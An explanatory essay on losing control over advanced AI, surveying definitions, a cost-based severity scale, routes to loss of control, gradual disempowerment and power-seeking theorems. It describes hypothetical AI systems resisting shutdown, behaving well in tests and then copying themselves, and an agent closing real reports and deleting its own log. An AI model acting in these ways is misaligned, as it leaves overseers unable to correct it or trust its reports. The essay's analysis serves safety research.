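# Loss of control over advanced AI: the risk, and the debate over prevention and hope

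## What does it mean to lose control over advanced AI?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, defines loss of control roughly as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. The situation is hypothetical, but Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, worried about it long before today's systems existed. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, spoke of the possibility that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" in future, a remark that the House of Lords Library quoted in a briefing for a parliamentary debate. McCallum added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

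Some researchers think human extinction is a plausible result of losing control over advanced AI. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. People who take the possibility seriously also disagree about whether to give the worst outcome the most weight or to put more effort into describing a good future and working towards it. Both disputes rely on the word "control", which writers on AI use in several incompatible ways.

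### The basic terms

"Advanced AI" here means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as today's leading systems, including future ones that would outperform people at most intellectual work. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as producing text, images and software, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little or no human involvement. It makes plans, creates files, uses the web and hands parts of the work to other agents. For example, a chatbot can tell its user which train to catch, while an agent can also buy the ticket.

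Misalignment is a tendency of an AI system to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. These intentions can conflict, as when a system helps a fraudster against the wishes of its developers and society. Misalignment concerns propensity, meaning how readily a system uses an ability, rather than the ability itself. For example, one system might be able to switch off its own monitoring but never do it, while another might try at every chance and fail. Neither case implies that the system has malice or any inner life. Bengio and colleagues define even "deception" by a system's outputs and their effect on people.

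Oversight means watching what a system does and judging whether it is acceptable. The safety report's glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. People can have either one without the other. For example, an operator may read every line of an agent's log but have no way to stop it, while a colleague who has a working off switch may not know when to use it.

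Drawing on the 2025 edition of the safety report, the House of Lords Library distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems themselves undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown, either because somebody built them that way or because they are misaligned. In a passive loss, people stop exercising real oversight, even though every system may be doing exactly what someone asked of it. The decisions may be too fast or too opaque to follow, people may trust the systems too much (automation bias), or rivals who automate more may be pulling ahead.

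### Four definitions

In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda closely related to the safety report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes both passive ceding and active undermining of control. The safety report's chapter on loss of control covers only active undermining.

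The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one of two legal texts that use broader wording. In the Code, loss of control means the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quote this passage in their comparison of definitions from across the field. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced the Code's safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

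They also reproduce the definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour meets the definition. An AI system might act contrary to its instructions or programming, deviate from its operators' rules, alter those rules or its safety constraints without permission, go beyond its intended scope, pursue goals other than the intended ones, subvert oversight or shutdown, or behave in any other unpredictable way that is harmful to humanity.

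| Text | How capable the AI must be | What people lose | Whether they can get it back | How severe it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report* | General-purpose; far beyond today's systems in the scenarios under discussion | Control | Only at extreme cost, or never | No minimum in the definition; the chapter concentrates on very severe cases |
| Bengio and colleagues, *Singapore Consensus* | "Advanced" | Control | No clear path | No minimum |
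| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | General-purpose; no further level | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown | No condition | No minimum in the wording; a large one by implication |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as Stix and colleagues quote it | Any AI system | Obedience to instructions and rules, or oversight, or shutdown | No condition | Harm to humanity, but only in the last item |

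The four texts agree more closely than the wider literature does on how capable the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found that some authors reserve the phrase "loss of control" for machines more intelligent than people, or for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The 2025 version of the Singapore text gave artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive work as well as a person) as its example of an advanced system, but the 2026 version omits the example.

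Some authors describe the failure as one of oversight rather than control. The research organisation RAND, for example, writes of situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI. That wording could cover a system that goes wrong while nobody is monitoring it, even if people could still shut it down.

The definitions differ most on whether loss of control includes cases where people can regain it. Stix and colleagues report that a coding agent recently wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the literal wording of the EU Code, this was a loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Under the safety report's definition it was not, because the user regained control at once. The senators' bill would include the case under its first item, which, read literally, would also cover a chatbot that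 answers in French after being told to use English.

Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters cannot have meant anything so broad. The Code classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category for harms that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, and a deleted database has neither feature. This argument is good, but their other one, that no concrete scenario in the research literature describes so small a harm, is weaker. Researchers seldom write scenarios about lost databases, so the gap may reflect only what they find worth writing about.

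The 2025 safety report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues asked whether this covered cases where recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The main text of the 2026 edition, which Charlotte Stix helped write, includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but its glossary still uses the old phrase.

The choice of definition matters to regulators. If it is too loose, companies would have to report every glitch, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf". If it is too strict, there may be little left to do by the time an event meets it. Older industries don't offer a definition that regulators can simply adopt. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain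 reaction or a missing radioactive source.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues then tried to work out what researchers mean by "loss of control" from the events they describe. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were described in enough detail to estimate the economic damage.

They place these 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever process it has already set off. In their image, interrupting the harm is like stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale of cost:

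score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds a little under seven points.

Two thresholds divide the scale into three degrees. The lower threshold is a cost of $1.4 billion, or about 62 points. Stix and colleagues based it on the $1 billion cost at which the US government, in 2011, treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Deviation falls below this threshold. It causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, and they do not count it as loss of control. Bounded Loss of Control falls between the two thresholds. It does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Strict Loss of Control lies beyond it.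 Eight of the 12 scenarios were classed as Bounded and four as Strict, and the least costly of the 12 came to about $30 billion.

Three invented cases show how far apart the categories are. In the first, an agent at a software firm deletes the customer database, and the engineers restore a backup over the weekend at a cost of $200,000. This scores 36, a clear Deviation. In the second, an AI system that clears payments for several countries locks out its administrators and copies itself to rented servers when they try to withdraw it. Shops close, wages go unpaid, and technicians need six weeks to replace enough hardware to remove it. The event costs $100 billion and scores 75, so it is Bounded. In the third, a group of AI systems takes over the world's weapons, factories and communications, and people never again decide anything that matters. This case is Strict and scores at or near 100.

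Stix and colleagues sometimes describe the Strict degree as extinction and sometimes as any maximally severe and permanent event, with extinction as the example. A takeover that leaves people alive but powerless fits only the broader description. All four of their Strict scenarios end in extinction, and they exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain. Their chart therefore leaves out most forms of passive loss.

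The axes are also a weakness, because Stix and colleagues use one cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both, and the points fall along a single diagonal. A program that copied itself from server to server for decades, and that nobody managed to remove, would be close to the maximum in persistence. Yet if it did nothing worse than waste a little electricity, its low cost would make it a Deviation. The chart in effect ranks disasters by cost, which is useful but doesn't show who was in control. It also rests on only twelve scenarios, some with costs from rough calculations, and Stix and colleagues warn that none of the boundaries is exact.

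### Control as setting and achieving goals

These definitions all leave "control" undefined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem starts there. They begin with what people want to do rather than with the machine. They note that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a good harvest. They define control as the ability to set goals that are within plausible reach but "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and winning a fair lottery is not control, because nobody can do it reliably.

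They name four requirements, and a parcel company, one of their own examples, can illustrate all of them.

The company must be able to set goals, such as delivering on time and at a profit, and to change them. When snow closes a mountain road, it must be able to send the parcels by rail, delay them, or cancel the delivery. If it keeps sending lorries up to the barrier, it has lost some control, even though every lorry runs perfectly.

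Control also needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. In a delivery company, for example, a dispatcher uses tracking data to see where the parcels are, decides what to do, and sends new instructions to the drivers. Any stage can fail. The data may be a day old, the dispatcher may be unable to decide among too many options, or the instructions may arrive after the lorry has left.

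A system also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity and enough different responses to handle whatever happens in its surroundings. The company needs enough lorries and drivers for the week before Christmas as well as for an average Tuesday. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, because ten spare lorries don't help if a company rule keeps them in the yard.

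Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The company influences its drivers indirectly, by setting routes and paying a bonus for punctual delivery. It can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar at weekends, but not a wish to get home early by leaving parcels under a hedge. Alignment trades off against variety, because the freedom that lets drivers cope with surprises also gives them more room to pursue their own goals.

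Control in this sense always belongs to somebody and concerns a particular goal. Chin and colleagues use a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the system *s* can reliably bring about the goal *g*. A person or group is in control of *g* if they have such a system available. The parcel company may be in control of its delivery times but not its costs.

AI far short of superintelligence can break any of the four requirements. Suppose the company adopts ordinary office AI tools. The board trusts a confident forecast and promises next-day delivery that the depots cannot manage, which makes the goal unrealistic. A route planner that learns only from customers with the company's app misses most of the elderly ones, so the sensing is faulty. Managers dismiss staff they believe the software has replaced, then lack the capacity to cope in December. A customer-service chatbot offers refunds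 against company policy. Chin and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an Air Canada chatbot gave discounts that the airline's rules did not allow.

People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. Floods of AI-made fake evidence and fake papers may leave courts and journals unable to do their work, even though no AI runs either institution. The definitions that describe AI as "outside anyone's control" fit such cases poorly. They also fit passive loss poorly, where people become less and less able to get what they want even though each system may be perfectly obedient. The goal-based account does better here.

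The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Under it, a parcel company loses control when a snowstorm disrupts its plans, just as it does when a bad forecast disrupts them, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Losses in their sense are common and come in degrees. Many examples like the Air Canada chatbot are therefore evidence that AI can disrupt people's plans, but very little evidence that a Bounded or Strict event is near.

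### Was there control to lose, and is it worth having?

Lee (2021), whom Chin and colleagues cite, argues that people never had control to lose. Watson and Brezovec (2025) reach a similar conclusion using social systems theory. In their view, political systems and public debate reproduce themselves by their own internal logic, and outsiders can disturb but not command them. They call control a collapsing "fantasy" and recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it.

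Chin and colleagues concede that nobody has absolute control, since no goal is certain and no system can meet every possible disturbance. But a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep, and attunement is much the same thing as control by constraints and incentives, so the disagreement is largely one of framing. They add that without the word "control" we could not tell a situation that people can steer from one that they cannot. This seems right, and it is enough for the idea of losing control to make sense. People who can achieve much less today than they could yesterday have lost something, whether or not they ever had full command.

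Nyholm (2022) raises a moral objection, questioning the assumption that control is good and its loss bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI systems might also be wrong. Vacek (2023) replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues avoid the question by arguing that people need control over the things they care about, such as the food supply, and might keep it without directly controlling any AI.

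The reply works only up to a point. If AI systems run the food supply, people can control it only while those systems' goals stay in line with theirs, or while people can still correct or replace the systems. The parcel company manages this with its drivers without owning them, but it can dismiss a driver. It would be in a much weaker position with a driver whom nobody could dismiss or replace.

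## By what routes could control be lost?

AI systems start out as software that somebody can switch off. Bengio and colleagues argue that three conditions would have to hold for one to get beyond human control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity or lets it get one. Even a capable system with a strong tendency to hide its mistakes does little harm on a computer with no outside connections.

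Bengio and colleagues wrote these conditions with active loss of control in mind. Researchers also describe two routes that don't require a system to work against anyone: an accidental one, in which many systems fail together too fast for people to respond, and a passive one, in which people slowly come to depend on AI.

### Capabilities, propensity and opportunity

The relevant capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and self-copying to new machines. Nobody knows which of these a system would need to escape control, or how much of each. Stix and colleagues point out that specialists disagree even on whether a system would need to copy itself to survive and spread on its own. Companies' danger thresholds also tend to cover one capability at a time, although a loss of control would probably require several in combination. In February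 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement quickly became dated, since leading agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Someone might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be freer. Bengio and colleagues think that emotional attachment to chatbots may lead some users to want the chatbots' restrictions removed. The more common worry is that a system could undermine control because it is misaligned, which can happen even when everyone means well.

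One way control could be lost is through goal misspecification, where developers give a system a goal that only imperfectly matches the one they intend. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a system to give correct answers, but the training rewarded it for answers that human evaluators approved of. The system got better at convincing the evaluators that its answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate.

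Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers have specified the goal perfectly. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. Going to that place earned the same reward as getting the coin, so nothing in the training favoured the intended rule over the accidental one. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It still navigated competently, and no number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the problem.

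Making AI systems more capable does not obviously solve either problem. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on opportunity, because people can restrict it today without waiting for researchers to settle which capabilities and propensities matter. They break it into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what the system is used for and where. A fault in a system that helps an army select targets, for example, would matter far more than a fault in one that transcribes its archives. Affordances are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or a login for renting computers. Permissions are what the operators authorise it to do with them. A system might be permitted to read a social media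 site but not to post there. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the affordances and permissions a task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same scheme under the names criticality, access and permissions.

### An agent in a medicine warehouse

A hypothetical wholesaler supplies 400 pharmacies and adopts an agent to plan its purchases. The managers want full shelves, but they tune the agent to reduce the number of shortage reports that pharmacies file, because reports are easy to count. The agent's goal is therefore misspecified from the start. Nobody notices, since the agent can only reduce the reports by ordering the right stock.

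At first the agent reads stock records and drafts orders, and a buyer approves each one. The worst it can do is write a bad draft. In spring it gets an email account for chasing suppliers, which is a new affordance. In summer the managers let it spend up to £50,000 on an order without approval. One night it confuses packs with pallets and buys enough saline to block the loading bay. The buyers find the invoice in the morning, send most of the saline back and lower the limit.

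In autumn the managers, tired of duplicate shortage reports, let the agent close them. They also give it administrator rights on the server that holds its activity log, so that it can repair the log at night without waking an engineer. The agent can now reduce the count by closing genuine reports, and it can delete the record of doing so. A weak model may never discover this, but in winter the software vendor upgrades the model, and the new one may discover it within a day.

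Of these changes, write access to the reports and the log matters most. The spending permission made mistakes more expensive, but the buyers could still see and stop them. The upgrade made abuse of the reports more likely, but without write access the upgraded model would have had to keep the shelves full or fail where the buyers could see it. Once an agent can alter the evidence people use to judge it, they may go on approving its work long after they should have stopped. This was also the cheapest change to refuse, because a separate server for the log costs very little.

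The wholesaler's situation is still far from a loss of control as the safety report defines it. An engineer can shut off the agent, and pharmacists will call to report empty shelves. The stakes are higher if every wholesaler in the country uses the same agent with the same flaw, or if an agent with similar privileges controls something more critical than a warehouse.

### Systems that work against their overseers

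The warehouse agent uses an opening that its managers left. In the active route, a system can also create openings, perhaps by exploiting a software vulnerability or persuading a badly informed employee to grant it more access.

One route might begin before release. A misaligned system that can tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and be released with its goals unchanged. It could then earn wider permissions by working reliably while hiding evidence of those goals. If it eventually copied itself to machines its developers do not control, switching off the original would achieve little. A mistake at any stage could expose the system, and some experts expect monitoring to catch such behaviour. The argument that a system would act this way is separate, and depends on whether access and survival are useful for almost any goal.

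AI companies' own laboratories are an especially sensitive place for a loss of control. *A Loss of Control Threat Map*, from Apollo Research, examines the companies' recent use of AI systems to automate their research and development. If those systems are misaligned and pass the misalignment on to the models they help build, each generation could inherit the faults of the one before and be more able to act on them. The staff who check a new model may also be relying on the old one for help.

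Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls loss-of-control incidents adversarial because the system adapts to its opponents' actions. Even after people contain it, dormant copies might remain on scattered devices, or it might start up again once they relax their measures. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends responses that escalate from isolating particular machines to cutting the power supply, and that stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

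### Failures too fast to stop

People could lose control of AI by accident, with no adversary involved. Gruetzemacher's examples include groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, and systems that end up competing automatically for scarce resources, such as energy or ready cash in financial markets.

Suppose all the country's medicine wholesalers use AI purchasing agents, and a factory fire interrupts the supply of one antibiotic. Each agent orders a little extra as a precaution. The manufacturers' AI sales agents detect a surge in demand and start to ration deliveries. The purchasing agents treat the rationing as confirmation of a shortage and order more of the antibiotic and its substitutes. Within ten minutes, they have committed most of the country's stock to the wrong places, even though every agent has followed its instructions.

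Traditional safety analysis looks for a broken part, but no part broke here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from safety-critical industries that handles such cases better. It treats a system as a controller that tries to keep some process within safe limits, and traces accidents to failures of that control, including those that arise when working components interact badly. An analyst using it would ask what the buyers could see, how late they saw it, and what they could do about it. Buyers who receive a daily summary cannot control a process that can exceed safe limits in ten minutes.

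A runaway of this kind usually ends when somebody breaks the connection between the systems. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-outs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Companies and regulators could introduce these now with fairly little political difficulty, which makes this the most tractable of the three routes. But a circuit-breaker helps only if people can manage without the systems while they are disconnected. A wholesaler that has dismissed all its buyers cannot halt its agents for a week without leaving pharmacies short. Gruetzemacher counts long-term dependence as another form of accidental loss, but it builds up over years, so no single event would trigger a circuit-breaker.

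### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of the passive route. They ask what keeps economies, states and cultures serving people tolerably well. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they exert more by being needed. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture dies out unless people produce it and pass it on. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

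If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. People who earn no wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want. A government that taxes automated firms and runs its offices and police with machines has less reason to fear strikes. Ideas have always had to leave their followers alive and productive to spread, and that limit also disappears once human labour is unnecessary. The losses reinforce one another, because rich firms with few workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a public used to AI decisions objects less. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

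Researchers have a little evidence about the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. These results concern individuals doing particular tasks, and whole institutions may behave differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests a link between individual and institutional behaviour. People will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the AI-assisted teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person in every job.

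The most detailed objection is in an Alignment Forum essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages may vanish but argues that income need not, because people own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax them. People with money would also still decide which culture finds an audience. A few people could become enormously powerful while everyone else had very little say. That would be grave, but some humans would still be in control. They would include the leaders of the main states and AI companies, who would have truthful AI advisers and strong reason to stop before losing their own power. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

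Jan Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a habit of shifting the burden from one institution to another. People expect the state to regulate the economy and culture to restrain the state, but all three are coming to need people less at the same time. This is a good answer to those who count on the government to rescue the economy. It is a weaker answer to the point about owners, whose income does not depend on their labour. But their property does depend on courts and police, and on AI systems that manage it faithfully.

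Much therefore depends on mild misalignment, in which systems do not seek power but flatter their users, play down bad news and serve human interests imperfectly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition to deploy such systems might disempower everyone, but doubts that the misalignment would last with millions of very capable systems working on alignment for years. This assumes that those systems would be aligned well enough to do the work properly.

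*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises the sociological objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow them down. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, and their strikes, political movements or open conflict make a smooth decline unlikely, even if the resistance fails or does great damage of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for the end point. People delegate decisions all the time, and their disempowerment is permanent only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A wholesaler that no longer employs buyers has not reached that point if it can still hire and train new ones.

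### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving, and competition between firms and between states to push AI into more critical uses, with more permissions and more ways to act, even if people are careful at first. Eventually, in their view, some system will have, or be able to obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

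Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, and so could what they call a pure malfunction, an error that involves no wrong goal. They give the example of a rare string of characters that caused some early GPT models to explain an unrelated word. They describe every deployment as "a roll of the dice" because, even if researchers solve alignment, nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

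Small risks add up if they stay constant. With a 1% chance of disaster every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total risk over all time stays below 2%. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning might hold off disaster indefinitely.

The argument by Stix and colleagues is weakest at an earlier step, the claim that competition will bring society to a state of vulnerability. They present this largely as an assumption. They define that state as one in which a catalyst is enough, so the catalyst's sufficiency follows from the definition. Adoption so far has been uneven. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that use of AI in the US ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Using AI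 is also a much smaller step than giving it administrator rights. Regulators can forbid some deployments, and Stix and colleagues would themselves rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefit.

Averages are only a partial answer, because one sufficiently capable system in one critical place might be enough for control to be lost. The step in the argument that relies on competition is most convincing for AI companies, which race one another and already use AI in their own research. It is less convincing for a power grid, whose operator may have no rival and answers to a regulator.

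Society would also have to be more vulnerable for a pure malfunction to cause a lasting loss of control than for misalignment to do so. When the warehouse agent confused packs with pallets, it cost the wholesaler money but didn't stop the buyers from correcting the mistake. Such a malfunction leads to a lasting loss of control only if people have already given up the means of stopping the system, or cannot accept the harm that using them would cause. Independent logs, working off switches and enough trained staff would let a society survive many malfunctions, but they might not contain a capable system that was working to defeat them.

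## Does the argument that a capable AI would take control hold up?

Those who expect an AI system to work against its overseers usually argue that survival, access and resources help with almost any task. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the two theses that most later writers start from. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, a very capable system would not have decent goals just because it was intelligent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate goals serve a very wide range of final ones.

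The medicine wholesaler's purchasing agent might aim to keep shelves full or to keep the number of shortage reports low. With either goal, it achieves nothing more once somebody switches it off, and it will probably achieve less of that goal if somebody gives it a new one. More money and better information would help in both cases. Staying in operation, keeping its goals and gaining resources are therefore useful to it, even if it neither fears death nor enjoys power.

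### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people use the instrumental convergence thesis to support claims of very different strength. Goal Realization is the claim that things like power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will therefore pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI will cause disaster depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the warehouse example supports only Goal Realization.

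Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Both examples depend on the agent having some value that weighs against the harm. An agent without one would have no reason to hold back except the risk of failure, so whether a capable AI would take control depends heavily on which values training produces.

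Philosophers also dispute details of the thesis. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing at anything it still wants. A natural reply is that an agent that still has the goal can foresee losing it and act to prevent that. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

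### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalise the intuition mathematically. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The agent maximises its total reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The theorems describe optimal policies, the behaviour of an agent that always finds the best course open to it.

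Power in this model is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* it is

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

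Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from state A include a relabelled copy of those open from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments favour A as favour B. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures is optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one, provided the agent can't reach either set by some other action.

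A simple example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a very patient agent will end up permanently switched off, running the old stock plan, or running a new one. The rewards for these three states are 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. Being off has the top reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent stays on in the other four. If there were 99 ways of staying on, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

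*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents. For one small environment, it raised the lower bound on the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from one-half to three-quarters. It suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best outcome for the video-game character Pac-Man.

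Thorstad accepts the proofs but disputes what people infer from them. One of his objections is that they concern avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they use "power" to mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

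Thorstad also imagines an environment called Dreamland, in which engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states. There the agent does something like counting sheep, and it can never leave. Since Dreamland contains the most options, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the toy case, with 300 ways of counting sheep and 99 ways of staying at work, idleness would be best about 75% of the time. If that is right, engineers could easily remove the danger. But if a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. A defender of the argument can reply that most goals concern the outside world, and that all kinds of idleness affect it in much the same way. That is plausible, but it is a substantive assumption about goals, and the theorems were supposed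 to need very few such assumptions.

Thorstad's most important objection is to the word "most". Counting possible reward functions gives no information about which ones training is likely to produce. Similarly, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could, on paper, have had the two numbers swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would not mean they had come any closer. The objection seems right. The theorems show that an agent will not usually accept shutdown by accident, so developers have to make shutdown acceptable to it, but the theorems don't show how hard that is.

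### How much can be predicted without knowing the goals?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards keeping its options open. Bias here means only that the agent makes such a choice more often than if it picked at random. Gallow doesn't think that power-seeking in general is among the convergent goals. An agent that wanted to leave less to chance might have a reason to remove people, since they are unpredictable. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people could also close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

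*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) answers Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that situation widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that is still running can usually choose to do nothing.

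Most real choices open some options and close others, and which choice is better for an agent can then depend on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Button X lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Button Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to get an outcome it likes with X, but has only a 5/6 chance with Y. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with X and a 1/2 chance with Y. The first agent would therefore choose X and the second Y, so neither button gives more power in a sense that predicts what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

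The ambiguity mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney concludes that most agents would find such power tempting, unless they could already expect a very good result without it or the attempt had too many downsides. The thesis therefore predicts much more about a system that could overpower everyone than about one with rivals of similar strength.

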